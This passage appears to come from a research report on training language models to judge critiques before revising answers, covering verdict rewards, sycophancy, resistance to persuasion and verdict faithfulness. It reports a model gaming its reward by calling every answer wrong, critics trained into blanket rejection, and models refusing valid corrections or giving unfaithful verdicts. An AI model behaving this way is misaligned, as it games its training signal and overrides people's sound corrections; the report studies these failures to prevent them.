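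In another of their experiments, the researchers let the reward for the second attempt flow back into the check, which normally learns only from its own reward. The model learned to call every answer wrong. If the draft is right, calling it correct earns 1 and ends the exchange. Calling it wrong earns 0, but the model can then repeat its answer and earn 1 for the second attempt. If the draft is wrong, calling it wrong earns 1 and a chance of another 1, while calling it correct earns nothing. Calling the answer wrong never lowers the total reward, so a model with any doubt does best to say it every time.

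Learning to judge might also improve first drafts, as it did for Yang and colleagues' solvers. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes switching to a phase in which the model judges its own attempts when its progress at solving problems stalls, and reports faster learning and better answers. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains solving and judging together and finds that the reward for judging rises faster than the reward for solving at every model size. That is expected for a task with two possible answers, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement in solving came from judging.

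### Critics that learn only from the revision

The strongest case for rewarding the verdict directly comes from work on critic models. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to read another model's solution, judge whether it is right and give advice. The other model then revised its solution. It had already learned to follow critiques faithfully, and its weights stayed fixed while the critic was trained.

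The researchers first tried three rewards that depend only on the author's answers. The first gave 1 for a right revision, and the second gave the difference in correctness between the revision and the draft. Both made the critic too conservative, so the author made fewer right answers wrong but corrected few wrong ones. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer right, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 otherwise. It made the critic too aggressive, so the author corrected more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right drafts or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

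The reward weights explain why the critic is aggressive. Let p again be the probability that the draft is right, and suppose that half of the revisions of wrong drafts succeed and that revising a right draft always spoils it. Calling the draft wrong then earns 0.5(1 − p) on average, and approving it earns 0.2p. The critic therefore maximizes its reward by calling a draft wrong whenever p is below 71 percent, although a threshold of one third would make the final answers most accurate. The other two rewards are maximized at that lower threshold, so some of the critic's caution was appropriate. Their weakness must be that the critic had trouble learning from them.

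Xi and colleagues then split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic received a reward of 1 for judging the draft correctly and nothing for the revision. In the second, it received 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct judgment, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table shows what each part contributed for a 3-billion-parameter critic on the MATH and AQuA tests.

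| Training of the critic | Right judgments (MATH) | Right revisions (MATH) | Right revisions (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward (an earlier method, CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| First stage only: reward for judgments | 78.7% | 45.9% | 54.7% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Both stages, no judgment reward or penalty in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% | 53.5% |
| Both stages in full | 82.8% | 48.6% | 56.7% |

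Rewarding the critic's verdict helped when it was combined with a reward for the revision. The author model solved 36.9 percent of the MATH problems without a critic. The full method, which uses both rewards, beat a critic rewarded only for revisions by 2.5 points on MATH and 3.2 on AQuA. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, the gap on MATH was 4.5 points. But a critic trained only to judge did no better on MATH than the one rewarded only for revisions, although its judgments were 9 percentage points more accurate.

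*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a similar experiment, in which one model, Bob, assesses the solutions of another, Alice. Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded directly for assessments that matched the truth, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading a third model of the correct verdict. The two rewards measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared, but the result shows that Bob could make the judgment and that the indirect reward was a poor way to teach it.

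How far this carries over to authors is uncertain. A critic judges a draft, so it gets no practice at checking somebody else's specific claim. Xi and colleagues' author also followed the critic, so the critic's mistakes went into the answer, whereas an author that judges critiques can reject a mistaken one. Finally, a critic's outcome reward depends on how well another model carries out its advice, while an author writes the revision itself, so its reward depends more directly on its own choices.

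Kumar and colleagues' models also became too conservative under a plain outcome reward. But *ReCrit* raised the recovery rate without any verdict, so directly rewarding the verdict is only one way to avoid this problem.

### Room to write

A model that has to explain its verdict on whether a critique is right can work through the problem again before it gives an answer. This could help even without training or rewarding the verdict.

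Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured the effect of giving models room to write before their final answer, without training them to judge feedback. Four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After each answer, the model received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It could then write a reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens before giving its final letter. Lee had switched off the models' separate reasoning mode.

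The same objection lowered or raised accuracy depending on how much the model could write. With a limit of 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers on MMLU and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent and corrected 43.2 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the shorter limit and rose by 3.8 with the longer one. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6 percent of its right answers under both limits, but the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 21.3 to 49.6 percent.

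Room for longer replies mainly helped the models fix mistakes. It did not stop them from giving in, and some gave in more often. OLMo-2-7B's flip rate on MMLU rose from 16.9 percent at 256 tokens to 19.7 percent at 1,024, and its accuracy gains at both lengths were within the margin of error. On ARC-Challenge, where its drafts were already 76.6 percent right, it seemed to lose accuracy even with long replies. This fits the threshold r/(f + r) from earlier in this report, which is 74.2 percent in this case.

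Lee also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were short, the same probe could also predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after accounting for the model's confidence, but it could not when replies were long. This suggests that a model without room to reason has a single tendency to change its answer, which helps or hurts depending on whether the draft was wrong. With room to reason, correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones seem to have different causes.

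Instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason did not make up for short replies. With 96-token replies, Qwen3-4B's flip rate went from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the instruction and its recovery rate from 13.4 to 14.2 percent, changes too small to count as an effect.

These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, with one objection that gave no reasons. Models that reason at length before they reply may already have enough room to judge the feedback, so a verdict step may add less. But the results make it harder to compare a model that writes a verdict with one that doesn't. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the model with the verdict also wrote a check that the others didn't, so the extra text might explain part of its one-point lead. The comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of the reward, because all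 versions wrote the same kinds of text and only the reward changed. They don't show whether the verdict is better than the same amount of free reasoning.

### An experiment with four arms

Separating these effects takes four versions of one model, all of which respond to the same critiques at the same length.

| Arm | Fine-tuning examples | Prompt asks for | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | Reasoned responses to critiques, with no verdict | Reasoning, then an answer | Right final answer |
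| Prompted verdict | The same | Reasons, a verdict, then an answer | Right final answer |
| Trained, unrewarded verdict | The same, with a correct verdict added before each answer | Reasons, a verdict, then an answer | Right final answer |
| Rewarded verdict | The same as for the unrewarded verdict | Reasons, a verdict, then an answer | Right final answer and right verdict |

Each step down the table changes one thing. The prompted verdict arm shows the effect of having the model state its judgment, the unrewarded verdict arm adds training on correct examples, and the last arm adds the reward.

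The critiques should come from other agents, be balanced and matched as in the second step of the recipe, and include both bare objections and specific claims. To keep the lengths equal, a program can prompt the model for its final answer after a fixed number of tokens, and prompt it to keep reasoning if it tries to finish early. The researchers should repeat the experiment at several lengths, since Lee's effect changed sign between 96 and 1,024 tokens. Only the final answer should count toward the outcome reward. If every attempt earned points, the model could end up calling every draft wrong in its unrewarded verdicts, as happened for Jiang and colleagues.

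If all four arms are equally accurate, the results favor rewarding only the final answer, and any benefit verdicts have shown elsewhere came from the extra room to reason. If the prompted verdict beats free reasoning but the two trained arms do no better than the prompted one, asking for a verdict is enough and labels are unnecessary. If the unrewarded verdict matches the rewarded one and beats the rest, training on examples is enough and the reward, the fifth step of the recipe, is unnecessary. The case for training an explicit verdict holds only if the rewarded arm is the most accurate at every length, in both verdicts and final answers.

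The same data can test the third position with little extra work. In the three arms with verdicts, a program can restore the draft in the saved responses wherever the model rejected the critique but changed its answer anyway. If this raises accuracy, the verdicts were better than the revisions that followed them, and a program should enforce them. A large gain in verdict accuracy with little gain in final answers would also suggest this, though it could also mean that the model recognises its mistakes but can't fix them. Looking only at accepted valid critiques would distinguish these explanations by showing how often the model tried to revise and how often it succeeded.

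Existing results suggest that the reward would add between 0 and about 3 points, so the experiment has to be large. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes roughly 9,600 cases per arm if the arms answer different questions, and fewer if they answer the same ones. Each arm also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by a point. The experiment is still feasible with small models, since Chen and colleagues trained theirs on four GPUs.

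## Whether training teaches judgment or only resistance

A worse model could score higher in any of those four arms. A model can reject every invalid critique in a test by rejecting all critiques, and training that rewards refusing to revise may teach it only to do that.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

If a training set contains 1,000 critiques and 800 are invalid, a model that always writes "reject" without reading them gives 800 right verdicts. A model that reads each critique and correctly judges 75 percent of the valid ones and 75 percent of the invalid ones gives only 750. A reward that gives equal credit for every right verdict would therefore push training toward always rejecting.

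| Model | Invalid critiques rejected | Valid critiques accepted | Right verdicts, 80 percent invalid | Right verdicts, 50 percent invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Judges each critique | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The imbalance also distorts a model that checks the draft. Suppose the model finds signs of the alleged error for 60 percent of valid critiques and 20 percent of invalid ones. In a balanced set, a critique with such signs is valid three times out of four, so the model does better by accepting it. In the set above, 120 valid critiques and 160 invalid ones have such signs. Only 43 percent of them are valid, so the model learns to reject critiques that its own check supports.

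That habit is right if 80 percent of the critiques the model receives in use are also invalid, but that share varies. A complaint that comes with a failing test is usually valid, whereas the strict reviewers in *BOBA* rejected about half of the correct code. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately for valid and invalid critiques.

The accuracy formula earlier in this report separates judgment from resistance, with a for the share of invalid critiques that the model accepts and t for the share of valid critiques that it accepts. The difference t − a shows how much the verdict depends on whether the critique is valid. It is zero for a model that rejects everything, accepts everything or decides at random, and 0.5 for the judge in the running example, where a = 0.2 and t = 0.7.

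### Training to resist, to accept, or both

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) reports an early experiment on one-sided training. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, so each conversation branched into a tree. Some replies argued from logic, emotion or authority, and others followed an instruction to give in or hold out. A program gave each reply one point if its answer was right, plus one for every right answer further down its branch. A reply that refused a wrong claim could therefore earn points from the right answers that followed it. The researchers paired replies that gave different answers at the same point in a conversation and used the pairs for preference optimisation, the method from the last stage of the chemistry experiment.

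They trained one copy of each model only on examples of resisting wrong claims, one only on examples of accepting right ones, and one on an equal mix. Examples of resistance were more common, so they discarded some to balance the mix. In half of the test conversations, the other speaker tried to talk the model out of a right answer, and in the other half out of a wrong one, so a model that never changed its answer would score 50 percent overall.

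| Model | Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
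| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist removed most of the models' ability to accept a correct argument. Training only to accept had the opposite effect on the largest model, but the small models were already easy to persuade and barely changed. Training on both gave the best overall score each time. It improved both abilities in the two Llama models, so it must have taught them something besides resistance. Mistral-7B kept far more right answers but corrected slightly fewer wrong ones, and it scored only six points above a model that never changes its answer.

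Training a model only to resist persuasion lowered its accuracy, which a test of resistance alone would have missed. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues challenged the original 70-billion-parameter model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent. The copy trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but it had scored only 43.9 percent before the challenge, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. The copy trained both to resist and to accept persuasion went from 73.2 to 73.4 percent.

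To study how the trained 8-billion-parameter model decides, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict when it would switch to the other speaker's answer. The predictions were correct in 96 percent of cases. Only two factors were significant: the probabilities the language model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. These two alone predicted almost as well. So the language model seems to compare the answers more than it examines the argument. This works as long as the more plausible answer is usually right, but a sound argument for a surprising answer would have little effect.

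### Pressure and evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* distinguishes unsupported yielding from rational updating. If the model's first answer is right, a user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. Giving up the right answer counts as unsupported yielding. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note supporting the right one, and correcting the answer counts as rational updating. The researchers tested four open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact verification and algebra. The table shows the average rates before any training.

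| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates after a reference note | Updates when the user presents the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. The same note was also 7 to 15 points less effective when the user presented it as a personal opinion, so the models were reacting to its source as well as its content.

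The researchers then used preference optimisation to train models on examples of resisting pressure, examples of updating, or both. Resistance examples alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding on fact verification by 32.9 points, but also lowered its updating by 53.7 points. Updating examples alone raised the same model's updating on algebra by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7 points.

Training models both to resist and to update helped more. Llama-3.1-8B yielded less and updated more on three of the four datasets. On obscure facts, yielding fell by 46.9 points and updating rose by 13.5, but on algebra both rose. Gemma failed to improve in both respects on one dataset, Llama-3.2-3B on two and Qwen3-8B on three. Training Qwen3-8B only to resist made it yield more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The researchers attribute its difficulties to a low yielding rate and a high updating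 rate before training, but in the table its updating rate was the lowest of the four models.

These results are less encouraging than those of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, and the models' internals may explain part of the difficulty. The researchers identified the 50 neurons and 50 attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed most to yielding, and did the same for updating. On the misconception questions, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of the neurons and 26 to 35 of the heads, depending on the model. Training that weakens the tendency to yield would then also weaken the tendency to update. Lee's probe similarly pointed to a single tendency to change answers when models had little room to write.

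The notes always support the right answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognise bad evidence. A model that adopts whatever a reference note contains would update perfectly. The reward of Mohsin and colleagues has the same gap. In both settings, a model could do well by learning to use a message's form to decide whether to trust it.

### A separate target for each kind of feedback

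*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* trains a model to respond to what the feedback is about. The model plays a student who has made a particular mistake, such as adding 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the numerators and the denominators separately. It then receives one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the mistake, for example by pointing out that the fractions need a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake, and generic feedback only states that the answer is wrong. A realistic student should correct the answer only after targeted feedback. The model's score is its correction rate after targeted feedback minus the average of the other two rates.

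Before training, the seven models tested scored close to zero. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, corrected 91 percent of arithmetic answers after targeted feedback, 89 percent after misaligned feedback and 73 percent after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

The researchers set separate training targets for each kind of feedback. After targeted feedback, the target reply corrects the answer. After the other two kinds, it keeps the wrong answer, questions the feedback or expresses confusion. GPT-4o-mini wrote these replies, then discarded those that showed the wrong behaviour in a second pass. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on a set of arithmetic mistakes and by 0.250 on multiple-choice questions from real schoolwork. The gains for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.447 and 0.090.

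Reinforcement learning further improved the score in most settings. After targeted feedback, the reward is +1 for a correction and −1 otherwise. After misaligned or generic feedback, it is −0.5 for a correction and +0.5 otherwise. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, a model that always corrects its answer earns an average of (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0, and one that never does earns (−1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0. Neither habit is rewarded on average, unlike in the set with 80 percent invalid critiques. With this mix, the average reward is exactly two thirds of the score.

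This is good evidence that training can teach a model to distinguish feedback by its content, which prompting had failed to do. It doesn't show whether training can teach a model to distinguish true feedback from false, because the student's answer is always wrong. Generic feedback that the answer is wrong is therefore a valid critique in this report's sense, and the training teaches the model to resist it, which is appropriate for a simulated student but would be a fault in an assistant.

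### Good feedback that doesn't help

Models can be too resistant to feedback even without training against sycophancy. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *PAG*) gave nearly ideal critiques to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and to three Llama models. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution if one existed, and wrote feedback on the error without revealing the answer. The answering model could try up to ten times.

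No model reached the accuracy it would have had if it had corrected its answer every time it received sound feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15 to 25 percent short. On multiple-choice questions, models could have found the answer by elimination, but they often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. Neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject predicted which errors would persist, and different models got stuck on different questions.

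Jiang and colleagues then had a language model sort the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds on four of the tests. It attributed 62.8 to 100 percent of them to resistance and most of the rest to poor feedback, and its labels matched human labels in 96 percent of a sample. But "resistance" covers any failure to use sound feedback, whether the model rejects the critique (a low t in the accuracy formula) or accepts it but repairs the answer badly (a low k). These failures need different training, and having the model state its verdict on the feedback in each round would help distinguish them.

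Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, studied outright refusals of proposed edits. The drafts had to follow simple instructions, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the proposed edit fixed this without breaking any other. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit without having seen that conversation.

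Across 85 drafts by four mid-sized models, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of the verified fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was within the margin of error, so there was no sign that models defend their own work. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the models that wrote the drafts cited a flaw in the edit, and in the other they cited a preference for the original.

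The model's reasons make it look as if it had caught a mistake nearly every time it refused, and sometimes it had. One author objected that an edit had added the required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme, which the program doesn't check. A verdict reward based on the program's labels would penalize this objection. The study doesn't establish how many refusals were sound, so its rejection rate is an upper limit on the rate of wrong refusals. It also relies on GPT-4o-mini, which had written 34 of the drafts, to classify the reasons.

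### What the model can't check

A model can't judge a critique better than it can check the claim. Suppose it can check 60 percent of critiques, valid and invalid alike, and judges those correctly, but can't tell whether the other 40 percent are valid. Let t be the share of valid critiques it accepts and a the share of invalid ones it accepts. If it accepts everything it can't check, t is 1 and a is 0.4. If it rejects all of those, t is 0.6 and a is 0. If it accepts half, t is 0.8 and a is 0.2. The difference t − a is 0.6 each time.

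Training that only changes how the model treats critiques it can't check will reduce one kind of error while increasing another. To reduce both, training has to enable the model to check more critiques, for example by teaching it to redo a calculation, run the code or look for a counterexample.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a critique adds to what a model can find by itself. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model plant errors in them. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised the answers with or without a simulated user's comment on the error.

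Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 percent of the errors without the comment and 95.6 percent with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained 32 or 35 points, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures one uses. Even a comment saying only that something was wrong produced gains of 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. Such a comment was always true in this experiment, so trusting it was a good policy.

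On comments from real conversations, the gains were 19 and 27 points. These figures are weaker evidence because the automatic grader agreed poorly with human annotators on this part of the data.

The researchers then tested whether models recognise a successful repair. They showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini chose the fixed version in 87.7 percent of cases where it had been able to repair the error without a comment, and in 72.2 percent of cases where it had needed one. It therefore judged less accurately, though still fairly well, where it couldn't find the error itself. An author judging a critique probably has an easier task, because the critique indicates where to look, whereas Gemini saw only the request and the two revisions.

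Some critiques can't be checked by the model. If a user objects that a budget is wrong because the company's financial year starts in April, the model has nothing to compare the claim with and can only rely on the fact that users are often right about such things. If its only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", it has to guess, and a reward for confident rejections would teach it to override people on matters they know better. A third verdict, "can't check", would let it ask for confirmation or make the change and state the assumption.

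### What the benchmarks miss

Even recent benchmarks tend to measure resistance better than openness to correction. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In each conversation, a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages, and a language model graded the replies against ten rules. One rule requires a model to keep its position if the user offers no new reasons, and another requires it to revise its position if the user does offer some.

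With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2 to 64.4 percent of the scenarios designed to test for it. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced the rate to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also made the models colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices in 41.8 percent of the scenarios that tested this, up from 5.5 percent. A prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth avoided this problem, although its sections closely match the grading rules, as Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge.

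The benchmark can't show whether the accuracy prompt also made the models less willing to accept a good correction. None of the eight models broke the rule about revising with new evidence under either prompt, even though at least 54 scenarios targeted it. That may be because current models update well when the evidence is clear, or because the scenarios were too easy. Either way, the benchmark can't detect an improvement or a moderate decline.

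Pulipaka and colleagues criticise SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, for treating every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the change is justified. SycEval records changes toward the right answer separately from changes toward a wrong one, but its combined rate includes both, so it can rise because a model has become better at accepting valid critiques.

The wording of SycEval's objections causes a second problem. In the benchmark's results, models are more sycophantic when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that only the early objection names an alternative answer in the benchmark's two mildest versions. When they added a named answer to the late objection, the share of replies that followed the user rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With a named answer in both, three of five comparisons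 reversed, and models followed the late objection more often. Their tests used small open models, not the commercial ones in the original benchmark.

Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. Comparing a model before and after training with a single prompt template could therefore show an improvement that disappears when the prompt is worded differently.

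The sampling method also affects the measured rate of yielding. If a model gives in on 20 percent of its attempts, we would find no yielding in a test that uses only its most likely reply, because the model usually stands firm. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 20 replies per question. The study of yielding and updating used only the most likely reply, so its rates may be too low or too high for a model in ordinary use.

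### A test on unfamiliar critiques

Real judgment should carry over to kinds of critique absent from the model's training. A model trained on disputes about arithmetic and trivia could be tested on objections that a proof misses a case, claims about what a program does, and complaints backed by a document. Each kind should include valid and invalid critiques, with some of the documents false and some of the rudest complaints correct. The table shows three invented results for such a test.

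| Result | Invalid critiques accepted (a) | Valid critiques accepted (t) | What training taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | |
| After training, case 1 | 15% | 30% | Resistance |
| After training, case 2 | 60% | 80% | Compliance |
| After training, case 3 | 20% | 75% | Better judgment |

A model that merely becomes more cautious accepts fewer critiques, both valid and invalid, and a model that becomes more agreeable accepts more of both. Only better judgment makes a model accept fewer invalid critiques and more valid ones. The result should also hold at several mixes of valid and invalid critiques, because a model that has learned the mix in its training set will do badly at others. Critiques that the model cannot check should be counted separately.

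Existing transfer results fall short of this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, which also reduced its adoption of misinformation on other question sets from 60.8 to 22.7 percent. But that test measures only resistance, and a copy trained only to resist adopted misinformation even less often, at 15.1 percent. The simulated students kept much of their improvement when the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other, but both datasets used the same three kinds of feedback. The study of yielding and updating used the same four datasets and the same kinds of message for training and testing.

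When both rates fall, as in Case 1, the model's judgment may still have improved slightly, because one rate may fall more than the other. To find out, a researcher can take the probability that the untrained model assigns to the verdict "valid" for each critique, and raise the cutoff for acceptance until that model also accepts only 15 percent of the invalid critiques. If it then accepts 30 percent or more of the valid ones, a stricter cutoff would have done at least as well as the training.

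## Whether the verdict controls the revision

Even if training teaches a model to accept more valid critiques and fewer invalid ones, including on unfamiliar subjects, its answers will improve only if its revisions depend on its verdicts. A model might instead decide whether to revise based on its confidence in the draft, then write a verdict to match. Such a verdict would be unfaithful, meaning that it did not help cause the decision.

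### From reasons to verdict to revision

In the earlier example, the model responded to a complaint about code with "Rejected: the list cannot be empty here, because the caller returns early." A reader who relies on this sentence assumes that the model rejected the complaint because the caller returns early, and that it left the code alone because it had rejected the complaint.

The link from the model's reasons to its verdict and the link from its verdict to the revision can fail independently. Suppose the model rejects a complaint that its code fails on empty lists because, it says, the caller returns early. If that reason didn't produce the verdict, a reader can confirm that the caller returns early and still not know how the model will treat the next complaint, because it may reject every complaint about empty lists. If the verdict didn't produce the decision about whether to revise,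 a reader can overrule the verdict and find that the code stays the same.

Researchers can test both links without looking at the model's internal activations. Some of the tests require inserting text partway through the model's output, which some commercial model providers don't allow.

### Counting mismatches

The easiest test is to sort a model's responses by whether it accepted or rejected the critique and whether it then changed its draft. A mismatch is an accepted critique followed by no change, or a rejected critique followed by a change. Researchers should count the two kinds of mismatch separately, because in the earlier running example revising after a rejection lowered accuracy far more than failing to act on an acceptance.

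Verdicts and revisions can often agree by chance. If a model rejects 90 percent of critiques and independently keeps 90 percent of its drafts, the two match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. The count of revisions should also include changes to the part of the draft that the critique addressed. A model that accepts that its proof skips a case, and adds the case, has acted on its verdict even though the theorem is the same.

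*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes models that accept a criticism and still give the wrong answer. The models judged causal claims in short scenarios, each containing a trap such as an overlooked common cause. A second model, the auditor, checked whether the first model's reasoning supported its conclusion and wrote a critique without knowing the right answer. The first model then answered again.

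The paper lists ten cases in which GPT-4o's revision didn't match its verdict on the feedback. In one, GPT-4o agreed that people were gaming a metric but still endorsed the policy that relied on it. In another, it called its previous derivation flawed and then gave the same answer again. It seems to have kept its original answer in about four of the ten. In the others, it hedged, declined to judge or repaired the argument wrongly. A count of mismatches should therefore separate cases where the model didn't try to revise from cases where it tried and failed.

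Chang and Geng also report that five models left 47.9 to 55.2 percent of detected errors uncorrected. These figures include errors that the models never conceded, so they are not mismatch rates. The auditor often misnamed the trap. When it reported a feedback loop, for example, it was right only 14.5 percent of the time, so a model that acted on the auditor's critique could still be wrong.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger count. The researchers asked five models questions about images of clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and people. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with a user asserting a particular wrong answer. A panel of language models then judged whether the model had given in to the user in its reasoning and, separately, in its answer. The table gives the percentages when the assertion came with the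 question. In the remaining 1.5 to 2.7 percent of responses, the model gave a different wrong answer.

| Model | Held firm in both | Gave in only in the reasoning | Gave in only in the answer | Gave in in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 53.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 15.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 58.8 |
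| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 62.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 36.3 |

The reasoning and the answer nearly always matched. The largest exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answer stayed right in about 8 percent of the responses in which its reasoning had given in. Most of these cases disappeared when the user objected in a second message, after the model had answered. The same judges rated the reasoning and the answer, so a changed answer may have influenced how they read the reasoning. But on a sample of 200 responses, three of the researchers agreed with the judges about as closely as with each other.

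### Swapping the verdict

Even near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the verdict controls the action. In the following invented example, a model responds to 100 critiques.

| | Changed the draft | Kept the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the critique | 47 | 3 |
| Rejected the critique | 2 | 48 |

The verdict matches the action in 95 of 100 cases. A researcher now stops each response just after the verdict, replaces the verdict with its opposite and lets the model continue. Of the 47 drafts that the model changed after accepting the feedback, it still changes 41 when the verdict is switched to a rejection. Of the 48 that it kept after rejecting the feedback, it still keeps 42 when the verdict is switched to an acceptance. The action stays the same in the five mismatched cases, so swapping the verdict changes the action in 12 of the 100 cases.

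The size of the verdict's influence is

P(change | accept forced) − P(change | reject forced)

The model changes 47 + 6 + 2 = 55 drafts when an acceptance is inserted in all 100 responses and 41 + 2 = 43 when a rejection is inserted, a difference of 0.12 in the rate of change. Without any intervention, it changes 94 percent of drafts after accepting and 4 percent after rejecting, a difference of 0.90. Most of that difference must come from something that affects both the verdict and whether the model changes the draft, such as how plausible it finds the draft. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' result is consistent with this: the probabilities a model gave to the two competing answers were almost enough to predict whether it would switch.

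In this example, the verdict still predicts well what the model will do. But if a person corrects a mistaken verdict, the model's action will change to match only about one time in eight. If training corrects 20 verdicts without changing whatever drives the actions, only two or three actions will change. The verdict could also predict actions poorly on new kinds of critique, where the two may respond to different features.

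Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a researcher running a real swap test should also reinsert the original verdict and count how often the action changes anyway. If some swaps push the action in the wrong direction, they cancel others in the difference, so the researcher should also report the number of altered actions. A hundred cases are too few for a precise estimate, since 12 altered actions are compatible with a true rate of roughly 7 to 20 percent.

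A harder problem is that the reasons before the swapped verdict still support the original one. If the model has just argued against a critique "because the caller returns early", the word "valid" looks like a slip, and the model may reasonably ignore it. The researcher can address this by pairing reasons for and against the critique with each verdict. If replacing the reasons changes the action much more than replacing the verdict does, the reasons mainly control the action and the verdict only labels them. Someone who reads the reasons could accept that, but a program that reads only the verdict could not rely on it.

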